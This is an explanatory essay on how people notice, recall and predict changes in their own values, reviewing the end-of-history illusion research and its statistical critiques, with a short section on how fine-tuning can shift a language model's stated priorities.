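# The end-of-history illusion and the failure to notice one's own value change, in people and in AI systems

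## What would it take to notice that one's own values have changed?

Values are what a person treats as important across situations, such as security, success, or the welfare of strangers. They show in the priorities people state and the choices they make, and they keep changing, mostly slowly, through adult life. Psychologists have long studied how well people keep track of that change. Some studies find that people perceive too little change in themselves, and others that they perceive too much. The best-known claim is the end-of-history illusion, the reported tendency to believe that one has changed a good deal but will change little from now on. Researchers have recently begun to ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, related questions, because developers keep retraining these models and can unintentionally change what they favour.

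Marta, an invented example, is 28, lives in her third city in five years and picks her jobs for the travel. By 38 she has turned down a posting abroad, moved her savings out of shares and bought a flat near her parents. No single decision felt like a change of outlook, since each had its own reason (a child, a bad year at work, a rent increase). When a friend remarks that she used to live for excitement, Marta answers that she has always been a careful person underneath. This is value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody specifically intended. She may well be wrong about her younger self, but it takes some care to identify her exact mistake and more to demonstrate it.

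### Putting a number on a value

Most research on value change uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which proposes ten basic values that people everywhere hold to differing degrees. The values are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success), power (dominance over people and resources), security (safety and order), conformity (restraint of impulses that would break social norms), tradition (respect for custom), benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature).

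Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Conservation (security, conformity, tradition) is opposite openness to change (self-direction, stimulation). Self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power, achievement), and hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. Marta's combination of more security and less stimulation is what one would expect from the theory.

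*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two questionnaires that dominate the field. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 value terms, and respondents rate each from -1, for a value they reject, to 7, for one that matters to them more than almost anything. The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead uses short sketches of a person, such as someone to whom being very successful matters, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. Researchers then average the ratings for the items that belong to each value.

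Many researchers also centre the scores by subtracting the person's own average across all items from each value, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) did in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. A centred score shows how a person rates a value relative to their other values. If someone rates everything one point higher at 38 than at 28, their centred scores don't change. A value's centred score can also fall while its raw rating stays the same, because the person's ratings of other values rose.

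Both questionnaires collect self-reports. A respondent who is mistaken about her present priorities will report them incorrectly, and only her choices could reveal the mistake.

### What counts as change

Showing that Marta's generation has changed takes a different statistic from showing that Marta has changed. Mean-level change is the difference between a group's average score at two dates. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the two dates, and it equals 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position. If everyone in a group gains one point on security, the average rises by a point and the rank-order correlation stays at 1. If half the group gains a point and the other half loses one, the average stays the same, though the rank order may be badly scrambled.

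Change within one person needs its own measures. Researchers can subtract her earlier score on a value from her later one, or correlate her ordering of values at one date with her ordering at the other, a measure called profile stability. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) applied all four measures to the personality traits of Americans across 50 years.

Averages also depend on whether each change keeps its plus or minus sign. Rises and falls cancel when directional changes are averaged, but add up when absolute changes are. In the group where half gained a point and half lost one, average directional change is 0 and average absolute change is 1. Changes can also cancel over time. Smallenbroek and colleagues followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017. On a scale from 0 to 8, the group's estimated average for openness to change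 went from 4.76 to 4.58 and back to 4.76, so comparing only the first and last dates would show no change.

Absolute change is not necessarily the better measure, because random errors in questionnaire answers don't cancel out once the sign is dropped. If the error at each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of *s*, people whose values have not changed at all will still show an average absolute change of about 1.13*s*. Anyone who compares perceived with actual change therefore has to say whether they mean signed or absolute change.

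### The arithmetic of noticing

To notice her change, Marta needs a correct view of what she values now, some record of what she valued at 28 (a memory, a diary, a friend who was there), and an occasion on which she compares the two. The first two requirements fit into a short calculation:

perceived change = believed present − recalled past

actual change = true present − true past

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

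perceived change − actual change = (believed present − true present) − (recalled past − true past)

or, in words, the error about the present minus the error about the past.

Say that on a scale from 1 to 7 security really stood at 4 for Marta at 28 and stands at 6 now. She sees her present priorities correctly but remembers the earlier figure as 5.5. Her perceived change is 0.5 and her actual change is 2. The shortfall of 1.5 comes entirely from her error about the past. Other combinations of error are possible with the same true values:

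| Marta's mistake | Recalled past (true: 4) | Believed present (true: 6) | Perceived change (actual: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the past as too similar to the present | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Holds an outdated picture of herself | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates how carefree she was | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Overrates security at both dates | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The answer is the same in the top two rows but for different reasons, so a low figure for perceived change is not by itself evidence of bad memory. In the bottom row, Marta is wrong about her values at both dates but right about the change. To locate an error, a researcher needs a measurement from each date and the person's own account of both. Many studies lack at least one of these.

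The calculation assumes that Marta compares the two numbers, but she may never do so. She could know both and have no reason to compare them, especially if her values changed without deliberation. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments designed to shift people's values, lists an unconscious route to value change alongside a conscious one. The comparison also requires a constant scale. A 6 for security may not mean the same to Marta now that she is a mother with a mortgage as it did when she was a lodger. Smallenbroek and Stanciu could test statistically whether their questionnaire items related to the underlying values in the same way from year to year, but Marta has no such test for her own ratings.

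### Three separate failures

People can miss a change in their values before it happens, after it has happened or while it is happening.

At 28, Marta may fail to foresee a change in her values, and no record can help her because the later value does not exist yet. The same arithmetic applies with the dates moved forward, so her error in predicting the change is her error about her future value minus her error about her present one. At 38, she may fail to recall her earlier value, as in the worked example. She may also fail to detect a switch as it happens. Experimenters have tested this by secretly replacing an answer that a person gave moments before, and they call a failure to notice the replacement choice blindness. Because the original answer is only seconds or minutes old, memory fading over a decade cannot explain the failure.

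These failures can occur separately, so evidence for one is at best weak evidence for another. Someone could predict her future badly but remember her past well, and a person who overlooks a swapped answer on a form may still know that she cared less about security ten years ago.

### How much adults' values do change

People can fail to notice a change in their values only if their values have changed, so it matters how much values actually change. Marta's two-point change would be unusual. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications on 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes they found were small and rarely matched what theory predicted. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found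 that value priorities were highly stable among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years.

Young adults' values change more. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people, aged 20 to 28, three times at four-year intervals. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power values became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change held steady. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so people's positions relative to one another were becoming more stable. Smallenbroek and colleagues found similar timing in a representative panel of 7,833 Germans, whose values changed mainly between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

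The longest Dutch series shows how hard it is to separate change from noise. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people for 12 years. The average correlation between a person's ordering of values at the start and at the end was 0.61, and for a quarter of the sample it was below 0.47. Much of this apparent reordering may be noise, because scores on the same value correlated at 0.53 after one year and still at 0.44 after twelve. If values barely move in a year, most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect 1 must come from imprecise answers or passing moods, and the next eleven years lowered the correlation by only 0.09. The youngest generation did show steady trends. For example, its scores for stimulation fell by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale over the 12 years. But that generation included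 only 106 people, and the sample as a whole had an average age of 50 at the start, so the results apply mostly to people past the age of greatest change.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but kept people who had missed some rounds, which gave them 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. About half of the variation in scores was within persons, but steady individual trends accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The rest of the within-person variation was fluctuation or error. The fastest average trend was a rise in universalism of 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, universalism would rise by a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade, which is probably too little for anyone to notice.

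There can be people like Marta even when the average change is small. Among the German peace activists, individual trends varied around the average trend with a standard deviation of around 0.17 points per four years, or about three quarters of a point over the full 18 years. If the trends follow a normal curve, roughly a third of the group ended up more than that above or below the average path.

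Large events can change the values of whole populations, though not always for long. Ron Fischer's team found that Australians' values were stable from 2017 to 2019. When the pandemic came, conservation values rose and openness values fell, but the fall in openness had reversed by late 2020, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *New research by Ron Fischer displays how core values changed*. Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, the newest attempt at an overall figure, and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. That figure deserves little weight, because the studies differ so much that Pop and David advise against reading it as a global effect. They also found nearly equal positive effects for self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which ought to move in opposite directions.

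For most adults over 40, "my values have hardly changed in ten years" is probably close to the truth, but people in their twenties who say it are more likely to be wrong.

### What a language model has in place of a past

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the results. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, an automatic procedure that gradually adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people.

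Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers may train the model to imitate sample answers, or strengthen the tendencies that produced answers graders scored highly. The source model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning. Its developer may keep a copy, but the fine-tuned model runs only on the new weights. Here, a model's "values" are only the priorities it states and the choices it makes in tests, whether or not it has subjective experience.

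During a conversation, the model's weights normally stay fixed while its context grows. The context is the text the model processes each time it produces a token: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any documents or search results the software has added. It has a maximum length. When the conversation ends, the model can no longer access this text unless the software saves it and inserts it into a later conversation.

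The record that Marta lacked can therefore be in different places. If a model's latest reply conflicts with one from ten messages ago, both are usually still in the context, word for word, although anyone who controls the software can falsify the record by editing the older reply. If fine-tuning moved a model's rating of security from 4 to 6, the old rating can still be found in the source model and in any test results the developer kept, but it isn't in the fine-tuned model's context unless somebody puts it there.

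## Do people expect their values to stop changing?

To test how well people predict their own change over a decade, researchers must either wait ten years or use people ten years older as a comparison. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) took the second approach. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and compared the change that people of one age predicted for the next decade with the change that people ten years older reported for the last one. The predictions were consistently smaller than the reports. They took this as evidence that people of every age underestimate how much they will change, and named the error the end-of-history illusion. Critics replied within days, and their objections are most serious for the study of values.

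### How the comparison worked

Nearly all the participants were recruited through the website of a French television programme about the secrets of happiness, and about four in five were women. In the personality study, 7,519 of them completed the Ten Item Personality Inventory, a short questionnaire on five broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier ("reporters") or as they thought they would ten years later ("predictors"). For each person, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the two ratings of each trait and averaged it across the five traits.

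They then matched the groups by decade of life, comparing the predictions of 28-year-olds with the reports of 38-year-olds, because both concern the years from 28 to 38. There were 41 pairings, from 18 and 28 up to 58 and 68. The matching is needed because people can be right to report more past change than they expect in the future. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality* describes adults aged 18 to 40 who thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but expected neither trait to change in the next ten. That is roughly how those traits develop with age.

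The same design served for values and preferences, and a much smaller study dealt with money:

| Subject | People | What they rated | Effect of looking forward rather than back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Ten items covering five traits | −0.14 |
| Values | 2,717 | Importance of Schwartz's ten values | −0.46 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Whether five favourites were, or would be, different | −0.19 |
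| Concert tickets | 170 | The most they would pay | +0.16 |

The effects are standardised regression coefficients, adjusted for age. A minus sign means that predictors predicted less change than reporters reported, and the plus sign in the last row means that people offered more for the future concert. If the two groups are equally large, −0.46 is a gap of about nine tenths of a standard deviation, and −0.14 is a gap of less than three tenths.

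### Values, and what happens with age

The gap between reported and predicted change was largest for values. Participants rated how important each of the ten values was to them now, and then either how important it had been ten years earlier or how important they expected it to be in ten years. Older participants reported and predicted less change, which is consistent with the evidence that values become more stable after early adulthood.

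The gap between predictors and reporters also narrowed with age, but Quoidbach and colleagues still found an effect of −0.34 when they compared predictors aged 50 and over with reporters aged 60 and over. (In the personality study, the gap was about the same size at every age.) They had too few older people to analyse each age separately, and left open whether the gap disappears very late in life. The supplement's table of participants by age appears to have the columns for values and preferences swapped. If so, only about 80 of the people who reported on their values were 60 or older, which makes the result for the oldest group rather uncertain.

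Dropping the sign also removes a lot of information. If Marta expects security to rise by two points, stimulation to fall by two and the other eight values to stay the same, her predicted change is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Someone who expects all ten values to rise by 0.4 gets the same score. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) point out in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* that the 2013 analysis therefore can't show which values people expect to become more or less important.

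Their own first study measured the direction of change as well as its size. They asked 124 British undergraduates to rate their values in the past, present and future, without specifying dates. The students expected self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness values to keep becoming more important, even though self-transcendence and self-enhancement usually move in opposite directions. They rated conservation values lower in the present than in either the past or the future. So these students did not expect their values to stop changing. They expected self-transcendence to rise more slowly in the future than it had in the past, as the end-of-history illusion would suggest, but the rises in self-enhancement and openness showed no reliable slowing.

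### Favourites, friends and concert tickets

Quoidbach and colleagues also studied preferences because people may well misremember how much they once valued honesty, but are less likely to forget who their best friend was. They asked people to name their favourite type of music, type of holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. Reporters said whether each was the same ten years ago, and predictors said whether each would be the same in ten years. Predictors answered "different" less often than reporters did. Here too the gap narrowed with age, to −0.08 in the oldest group.

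For the study of concert tickets, the researchers recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years, which averaged $129. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and what they would pay to see it in the coming week, which averaged $80. The researchers interpreted the 61% difference as a mistake, since people were willing to pay extra for a taste that they would probably lose.

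*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach et al., 2013) offers two possible causes but notes that its data cannot establish either. The first is that people like to think that their values are admirable and that they know themselves well, and the prospect of change threatens both beliefs. The second is that imagining a new self is harder than remembering an old one, and people may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. In *Why You Won't Be the Person You Expect to Be* (Tierney, 2013), Dan McAdams, a psychologist who studies the stories people tell about their lives, describes something similar. He often hears complex, dynamic accounts of the past followed by vague futures in which little happens.

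People may predict little change in their own personality because they underestimate how much anyone's personality changes, rather than because of a special blindness about themselves. The social psychologist Leaf Van Boven told Miller (2013), in *Your Elusive Future Self*, that people fully expect others to change. But according to *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, laypeople underestimate how much personality traits change, and do so far more consistently than for health or leisure.

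### Bad foresight or bad memory?

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, made the most obvious complaint, which is that nobody had measured how much the participants really changed. The gap between the two groups can be split into two errors:

reported − predicted = (reported − actual) + (actual − predicted)

The first bracket is the reporters' error about the past, and the second is the predictors' error about the future. Suppose 38-year-olds report an average change of 2 points over the past decade, and 28-year-olds predict a change of 1 point over the next. If people really change by 2 points between 28 and 38, the predictors are wrong, but if they change by 1, the predictors are right and the reporters have exaggerated. The survey results alone are consistent with both cases and anything in between. The equation also assumes that both groups face the same actual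 change, but the reporters were describing the years from about 2001 to 2011 and the predictors the years from 2011 to 2021.

Quoidbach and colleagues had foreseen this and compared their results with a measure of actual change. The Survey of Midlife Development in the United States (MIDUS) had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. For each pair of ratings, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone's two ratings are identical and falls as they differ more. It was 0.52 between the two MIDUS tests. In their own sample, it was 0.51 between present and recalled personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. Recalled change was therefore almost exactly as large as actual change in the MIDUS sample, while predicted change was clearly smaller. The researchers inferred that bad predictions caused at least part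 of the gap between recalled and predicted change.

The match is looser than those figures suggest. MIDUS used a different personality questionnaire and scale, which the researchers said ruled out a direct comparison of the scores. The samples also differed, since the MIDUS participants were Americans with an average age of 47 and were 55% women, while the French viewers averaged 40 and were 80% women.

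Noise also complicates the comparison. MIDUS participants answered on two occasions about a decade apart, so passing moods and careless answers lowered their correlation. The French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting, in the same mood. If people who repeated the MIDUS questionnaire after a short interval produced a correlation of 0.8, then 0.52 over the decade would correspond to about 0.65 in the underlying traits (0.52 ÷ 0.8). That is the predictors' figure, so the reporters would be the ones who were wrong. The 0.8 is an assumption, and the French answers also contain some noise, but the close agreement between 0.51 and 0.52 can't show whether the predictors or the reporters were wrong.

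MIDUS supplied a check only for personality. Jarrett notes that the values study had no comparable safeguard against faulty memory, and that the researchers cited no evidence that people remember their old preferences accurately, although it is hard to doubt that they remember the name of a best friend. Later studies have tested recalled values directly or followed the same people from prediction to outcome. The original team came to see the need for such studies, and *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) lists their 2013 paper among those limited by relying on retrospective reports.

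### How a good forecast can look like an illusion

On his blog, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone's memory were perfect. As David Berreby summarised it on Big Think, a person can expect to change and still answer "no change" to every specific question without making a mistake.

Suppose Marta knows that each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. She should expect 5 × 0.4 = 2 changes. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them stay the same is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But she has to answer about one favourite at a time, and "the same" has a 60% chance of being right for each one, so her best answer is "the same" on all five. The researchers would record a prediction of no change. Ten years later, people like her would truthfully report two changes on average, and the result would look like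 an end-of-history illusion.

The method can also overstate how much change people expect. If each of Marta's five favourites had a 60% chance of changing, her best answer for each would be "different", although she should expect only three to change. The method understates expected change only when each item is more likely to stay the same than to change.

Ratings on a scale have the same problem. A person might rate a value at 5 and think the rating is equally likely to rise or fall by 1. Their best single forecast is then 5, the average of 4 and 6, so the predicted change is 0. The possible rise and fall cancel, as rises and falls do across the members of a group. But the expected absolute change is 1, because the rating will move by one point in either case.

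In general, if *c* is the present rating, *X* the unknown future one, and E the average over everything that might happen,

|E(*X*) − *c*| ≤ E|*X* − *c*|

If predictors give their average expectation, the left side is the change the researchers calculated for them. The right side is the average change the researchers would find in reporters with perfect memories. The two are equal only when a person is certain which way any change will go. If the person above thinks a rise has a 70% chance and a fall 30%, the best forecast is 5.4, so the predicted change is 0.4, well below 1. The objection therefore also applies to people who, like the British undergraduates, expect a value to become more important but aren't certain it will.

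The online discussion *the end of history illusion (2013)* makes the same argument about share prices. Someone can give today's price as their best guess for Apple's price in six months without predicting that the price won't move. Others raised similar doubts as soon as the paper appeared. The day after the news broke, the blog post *I wish I knew now what I'll know then (2013)* argued that the best guess about one's future self may be one's present self. Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making at Yale, told Miller that people might expect substantial change but, not knowing what form it would take, "just predict the status quo". He had found the same gap between past and future change in a smaller study published in 2003.

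Ellenberg had written that the error "kills a big chunk of the paper". The magazine *The Psychologist* asked for a second opinion, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion (2013)* agreed with Ellenberg. According to the same post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data and found that the effect largely disappeared, though only some of the data sets allowed the test. This second-hand account of an informal exercise deserves little weight.

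The MIDUS comparison does not answer this objection. If every participant expected a large change in an unknown direction and so repeated their present ratings, the intraclass correlation for predictions would be 1. Sensible forecasters would therefore be expected to produce a figure like 0.65, which is higher than the 0.52 for actual change.

Ellenberg's argument shows only that the gap could arise without an illusion, but the paper's supplement suggests that the argument matters in practice. Participants in the preferences study answered on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and Quoidbach and colleagues later reduced the answers to two categories for clarity. On the full scale, Marta could have expressed her 40% chance with a middling answer. The effect on that scale was statistically significant but small, at −0.06, about a third of the published −0.19.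 Reducing a scale to two categories usually weakens an effect, so the much larger published figure fits Ellenberg's explanation well.

### Asking how much, without asking which way

Quoidbach and colleagues had seen part of this problem before publication. They asked a separate sample of 1,163 adults simply how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they thought they would over the next ten. Somebody who expects a large change but has no idea of its direction can say so in answer to this question. Predictors still gave lower answers than reporters ten years older. (A further sample of 613 people answered the personality questionnaire for both the past and the future, and the gap appeared again, so it probably didn't come from two groups reading the trait words differently. That version leaves Ellenberg's objection untouched.)

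Answers to the direct question are the best evidence in the paper for a real difference between how people see their past and their future. Berreby considered this the only study that compared like with like. Jarrett thought it didn't entirely deal with the problem of direction, and there is some reason to agree, because people may answer by picturing one likely future self and judging how different it looks. The answers are also too vague to check. No measurement could show that somebody who said "a lot" should have said "a little", so we can't tell whether predictors expected too little change or reporters remembered too much.

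Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to the concert study either, because a price can reflect uncertainty. If Marta thinks a ticket has a 60% chance of being worth $150 to her in ten years and a 40% chance of being worth $50, she can offer the average, $110. But the study has other weaknesses. As Jarrett points out, people know things about their old favourite band that nobody can know about a current one. They may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times. Some participants may also have expected tickets to cost more in ten years.

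The remaining study, on values, had the largest effect and bears most directly on Marta. Both objections apply to it because it relied on recalled values and took absolute differences from single forecasts. The 2013 paper also reported no direct question about values.

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, later supplied one. They had 82 students at a British university and 135 Chinese students at a university in Macau rate Schwartz's ten values for the present and for ten years earlier or later. The students then said directly, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much their values had changed or would change:

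| | Recalled change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| British students, from ratings of ten values | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students, from ratings of ten values | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| British students, direct question | 5.10 | 3.83 |
| Chinese students, direct question | 4.68 | 4.67 |

The gap between past and future appears with both methods among the British students, so Ellenberg's artefact can't explain their answers to the direct question. The Chinese students show almost no gap with either method, so whatever produces it doesn't seem to be common to all people.

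In the ratings, British and Chinese students predicted nearly the same amount of change, but the British students recalled more. Guo and Spina argue that Chinese people tend to feel the past as closer than Westerners do, and therefore see less change between then and now. If they are right, the British gap has at least as much to do with recall as with prediction. Answers to the direct question fit this explanation less well, because there the British students also predicted less change than the Chinese students did.

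Unlike the 2013 team, Guo and Spina compared people of the same age. Their British students were 22 on average, so they were looking back to age 12 and forward to 32. They may have been correct to report more change in the past decade than they expected in the next, since most people's priorities change during adolescence. The Chinese students, at 19, were looking back even further into childhood but showed no gap, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But nobody measured either group's values ten years earlier or later to check their memories and predictions.

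## Do predictions of personal change fall short when the same people are followed?

Researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory if they ask people what they expect and check years later what happened. Hardly anyone seems to have done this for values. The largest follow-up measured life satisfaction, which isn't a value, but the dispute over its results concerns problems that also affect the two small follow-ups that did include values.

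### Life satisfaction in three waves

Quoidbach and colleagues used the first two waves of the MIDUS survey to check their 2013 findings on personality, and MIDUS later added a third wave. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) analysed the 2,390 Americans who answered all the relevant questions in all three waves, about nine years apart. In the second wave, when their average age was 55, participants rated their present lives, their lives ten years earlier and the lives they expected in ten years, from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). Harris and Busseri compared these ratings with the same people's ratings of their present lives in the first and third waves.

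| Period | Average rating given in the second wave | Average rating given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 7.45 (recalled) | 7.91 |
| Second wave | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| Third wave | 8.20 (predicted) | 7.94 |

On average, people believed their lives had improved by half a point and would improve by another fifth of a point, but the ratings they gave at the time barely changed. Adults under 60 were too negative about the past and too hopeful about the future. Those over 60 recalled the past fairly accurately but expected more decline than occurred.

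Harris and Busseri also compared how much each person expected to change, in either direction, with how much they did change. About 38% were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. Most of those who expected too little had predicted no change at all. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people (64%) were accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the end-of-history illusion. But 74% were accurate or expected too little. Among the people who were wrong, those who expected too little outnumbered those who expected too much by about four to three.

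"Accurate" also overstates how well people predicted. Only 31.6% predicted their later rating exactly. The other 6% or so who counted as accurate changed by the amount they predicted but in the opposite direction, like someone who expects to go from 7 to 8 and drops to 6.

### The argument about direction

Quoidbach and colleagues reanalysed the survey and came to the opposite conclusion. They included predictions from the first wave as well as the second, which gave them 3,909 people, and found that life satisfaction changed by 0.15 points more than people had predicted. The shortfall appeared among people from their early forties to their early seventies. They argued that Harris and Busseri had been misled by averages, in which one person's rise cancels another's fall.

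Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that they had analysed individuals too, and that the real disagreement was about whether to count the direction of each person's change or only its size. They ran both analyses on their original 2,390 people. Ignoring direction, people changed by an average of 0.97 points but had predicted 0.82, so they had expected too little change. When direction was counted, people had expected to end up 0.26 points higher than they did, so they had expected too much improvement.

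An invented example shows how both can be true. Four people each give a rating of 7 today. Ten years later, Ana and Ben give an 8, and Carla and Dov give a 6. The table compares these later ratings with three sets of predictions the four might have made.

| | Actual change | All expect a rise | All expect no change | Ana and Carla expect a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
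| Carla | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dov | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average directional change | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If all four expect a rise, their predictions look accurate for absolute change but too optimistic for directional change. If they all expect no change, the directional prediction looks accurate, but the absolute one is far too low. In the last column, they expect both too much improvement and too little absolute change, as the MIDUS participants did.

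The two teams therefore agree on the numbers. The direction of change is needed to tell whether older people are too gloomy, but absolute change is more useful for telling whether people realise how different they will be. Even on that measure, the illusion did not appear at every age. Busseri and Harris found the largest shortfall, 0.27 points, among people in their sixties. People in their thirties and those aged 70 or over had predicted slightly more absolute change than they went through.

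### How much of the change is noise?

Absolute change has a weakness of its own, because random error inflates it even when nothing has really changed. If each rating includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two ratings of an unchanged satisfaction has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The average size of a normally distributed quantity centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so

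average apparent change = √2 × √(2/π) × *s* ≈ 1.13*s*

If *s* is 0.5, that comes to 0.56 points. Noise adds less than this when there is also real change, because errors sometimes offset part of that change.

Even so, a little noise could produce the gap in the MIDUS results. If real changes follow a normal curve and average 0.82 points, as predicted, an *s* of about 0.46 points on the 0-to-10 scale would raise the apparent average to 0.97. Predictions suffer less from this kind of error, because people rated their present and future in one sitting.

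Harris and Busseri's published correlations suggest that the wobble was larger than that. Ratings from neighbouring waves correlated at 0.46 and 0.52, and ratings from the first and third waves, 18 years apart, at 0.45. If the ratings contained no noise, and first-wave ratings didn't help predict third-wave ratings once second-wave ratings were known, the 18-year correlation should have been about 0.46 × 0.52 = 0.24. The simplest explanation is that nearly half of the variation in ratings at any one time is error or temporary ups and downs, which would make *s* about 1 point.

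The formula then gives 1.1 points of apparent change, more than the 0.97 observed. This is only a rough estimate, because a normal curve is a poor fit for whole-number ratings, where many people give the same number again. It also counts some real changes in satisfaction as noise, such as when somebody gives a 5 during a divorce and an 8 nine years later. But a difference of 0.15 points is small compared with this much fluctuation.

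None of the three papers in the exchange describes a correction for noise. Busseri and Harris stress that they counted a prediction as wrong only if it was off by at least one point, but one point is the smallest difference the scale can record, so this does little to rule out noise. A better check would be to ask the same people again after a week or two, when little can have changed, and see how far their answers differ.

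The published correlations also raise a more basic doubt about whether absolute change is a good test of foresight. People's present ratings in the second wave had a correlation of 0.52 with their third-wave ratings, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.36. Together with the published averages and standard deviations, these figures imply that predictions missed the later rating by about 1.8 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). If everyone had repeated their present rating, the error would have been about 1.5 points.

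So these people would have made better predictions by expecting no change. Yet their predicted absolute change would then have been 0 against an actual 0.97, which is the largest end-of-history illusion possible. Ellenberg's objection to the 2013 survey still applies when the same people are followed, because they still have to give a single best guess about an uncertain future.

### Two follow-ups that included values

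*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed two groups of young Americans, both with an average age of about 22. The first group was 155 college students, surveyed in December 2013 and again a year later. The second was 203 students about to graduate, surveyed in May 2016 and again in September, after most of them would have left college.

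On the first occasion, participants rated their personality and Schwartz's ten values, and predicted the ratings they would give on the second. On the second, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The graduating students also answered ten factual questions each time and estimated their present, future and past scores. The second set of questions was different but similarly difficult. The test scores gave the researchers an outcome that did not depend on self-report.

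The design provides everything needed to separate bad foresight from bad memory. The table gives the average results across six measures (three of personality, two of values and one of quiz performance) in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Absolute change | Directional change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted minus actual | −0.72 | +0.22 |
| Recalled minus actual | −0.51 | −0.03 (not reliable) |
| Predicted minus recalled | −0.18 | +0.30 |

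At face value, people underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. The third row shows the gap between recalled and predicted change that was found in 2013, but it is small compared with the gaps in the other two rows. If people also recall less change than actually occurred, comparing their predictions with their recollections understates how far their predictions fall short.

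However, the first two rows compare changes that people imagined in one sitting with ratings from two occasions, so noise inflates the figure for actual change in both. Molouki and colleagues measured the noise in their personality questionnaires by giving them to a separate group of 215 people twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.80 for a five-item questionnaire and 0.92 for a ten-item one. The researchers did not use these figures to adjust their results, and they reported no such check for values.

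The ten-item questionnaire was also the only one of the six measures that did not show the general pattern for absolute change. The graduating students rated the same five traits on both questionnaires over the same four months, and the pattern appeared with the noisier questionnaire but not with the more reliable one. This would be expected if noise produced much of the apparent underestimation, but it doesn't prove that, because the short questionnaire used a slider from 0 to 100 and the longer one a seven-point scale. Molouki and colleagues noted the disagreement and called for closer study of their personality measures.

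The quiz doesn't rely on self-report, but its scores still vary by chance. If someone has an even chance of answering each question correctly, their scores on two ten-question quizzes will differ by about 1.8 points on average, even if they have learned and forgotten nothing in between.

Noise is less of a problem when comparing predicted with recalled change, since both come from ratings that people made in a single sitting. The difference of 0.18 is therefore the safest of the three results for absolute change, but it can't show whether the predictions or the memories were wrong.

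### Did people overlook decline?

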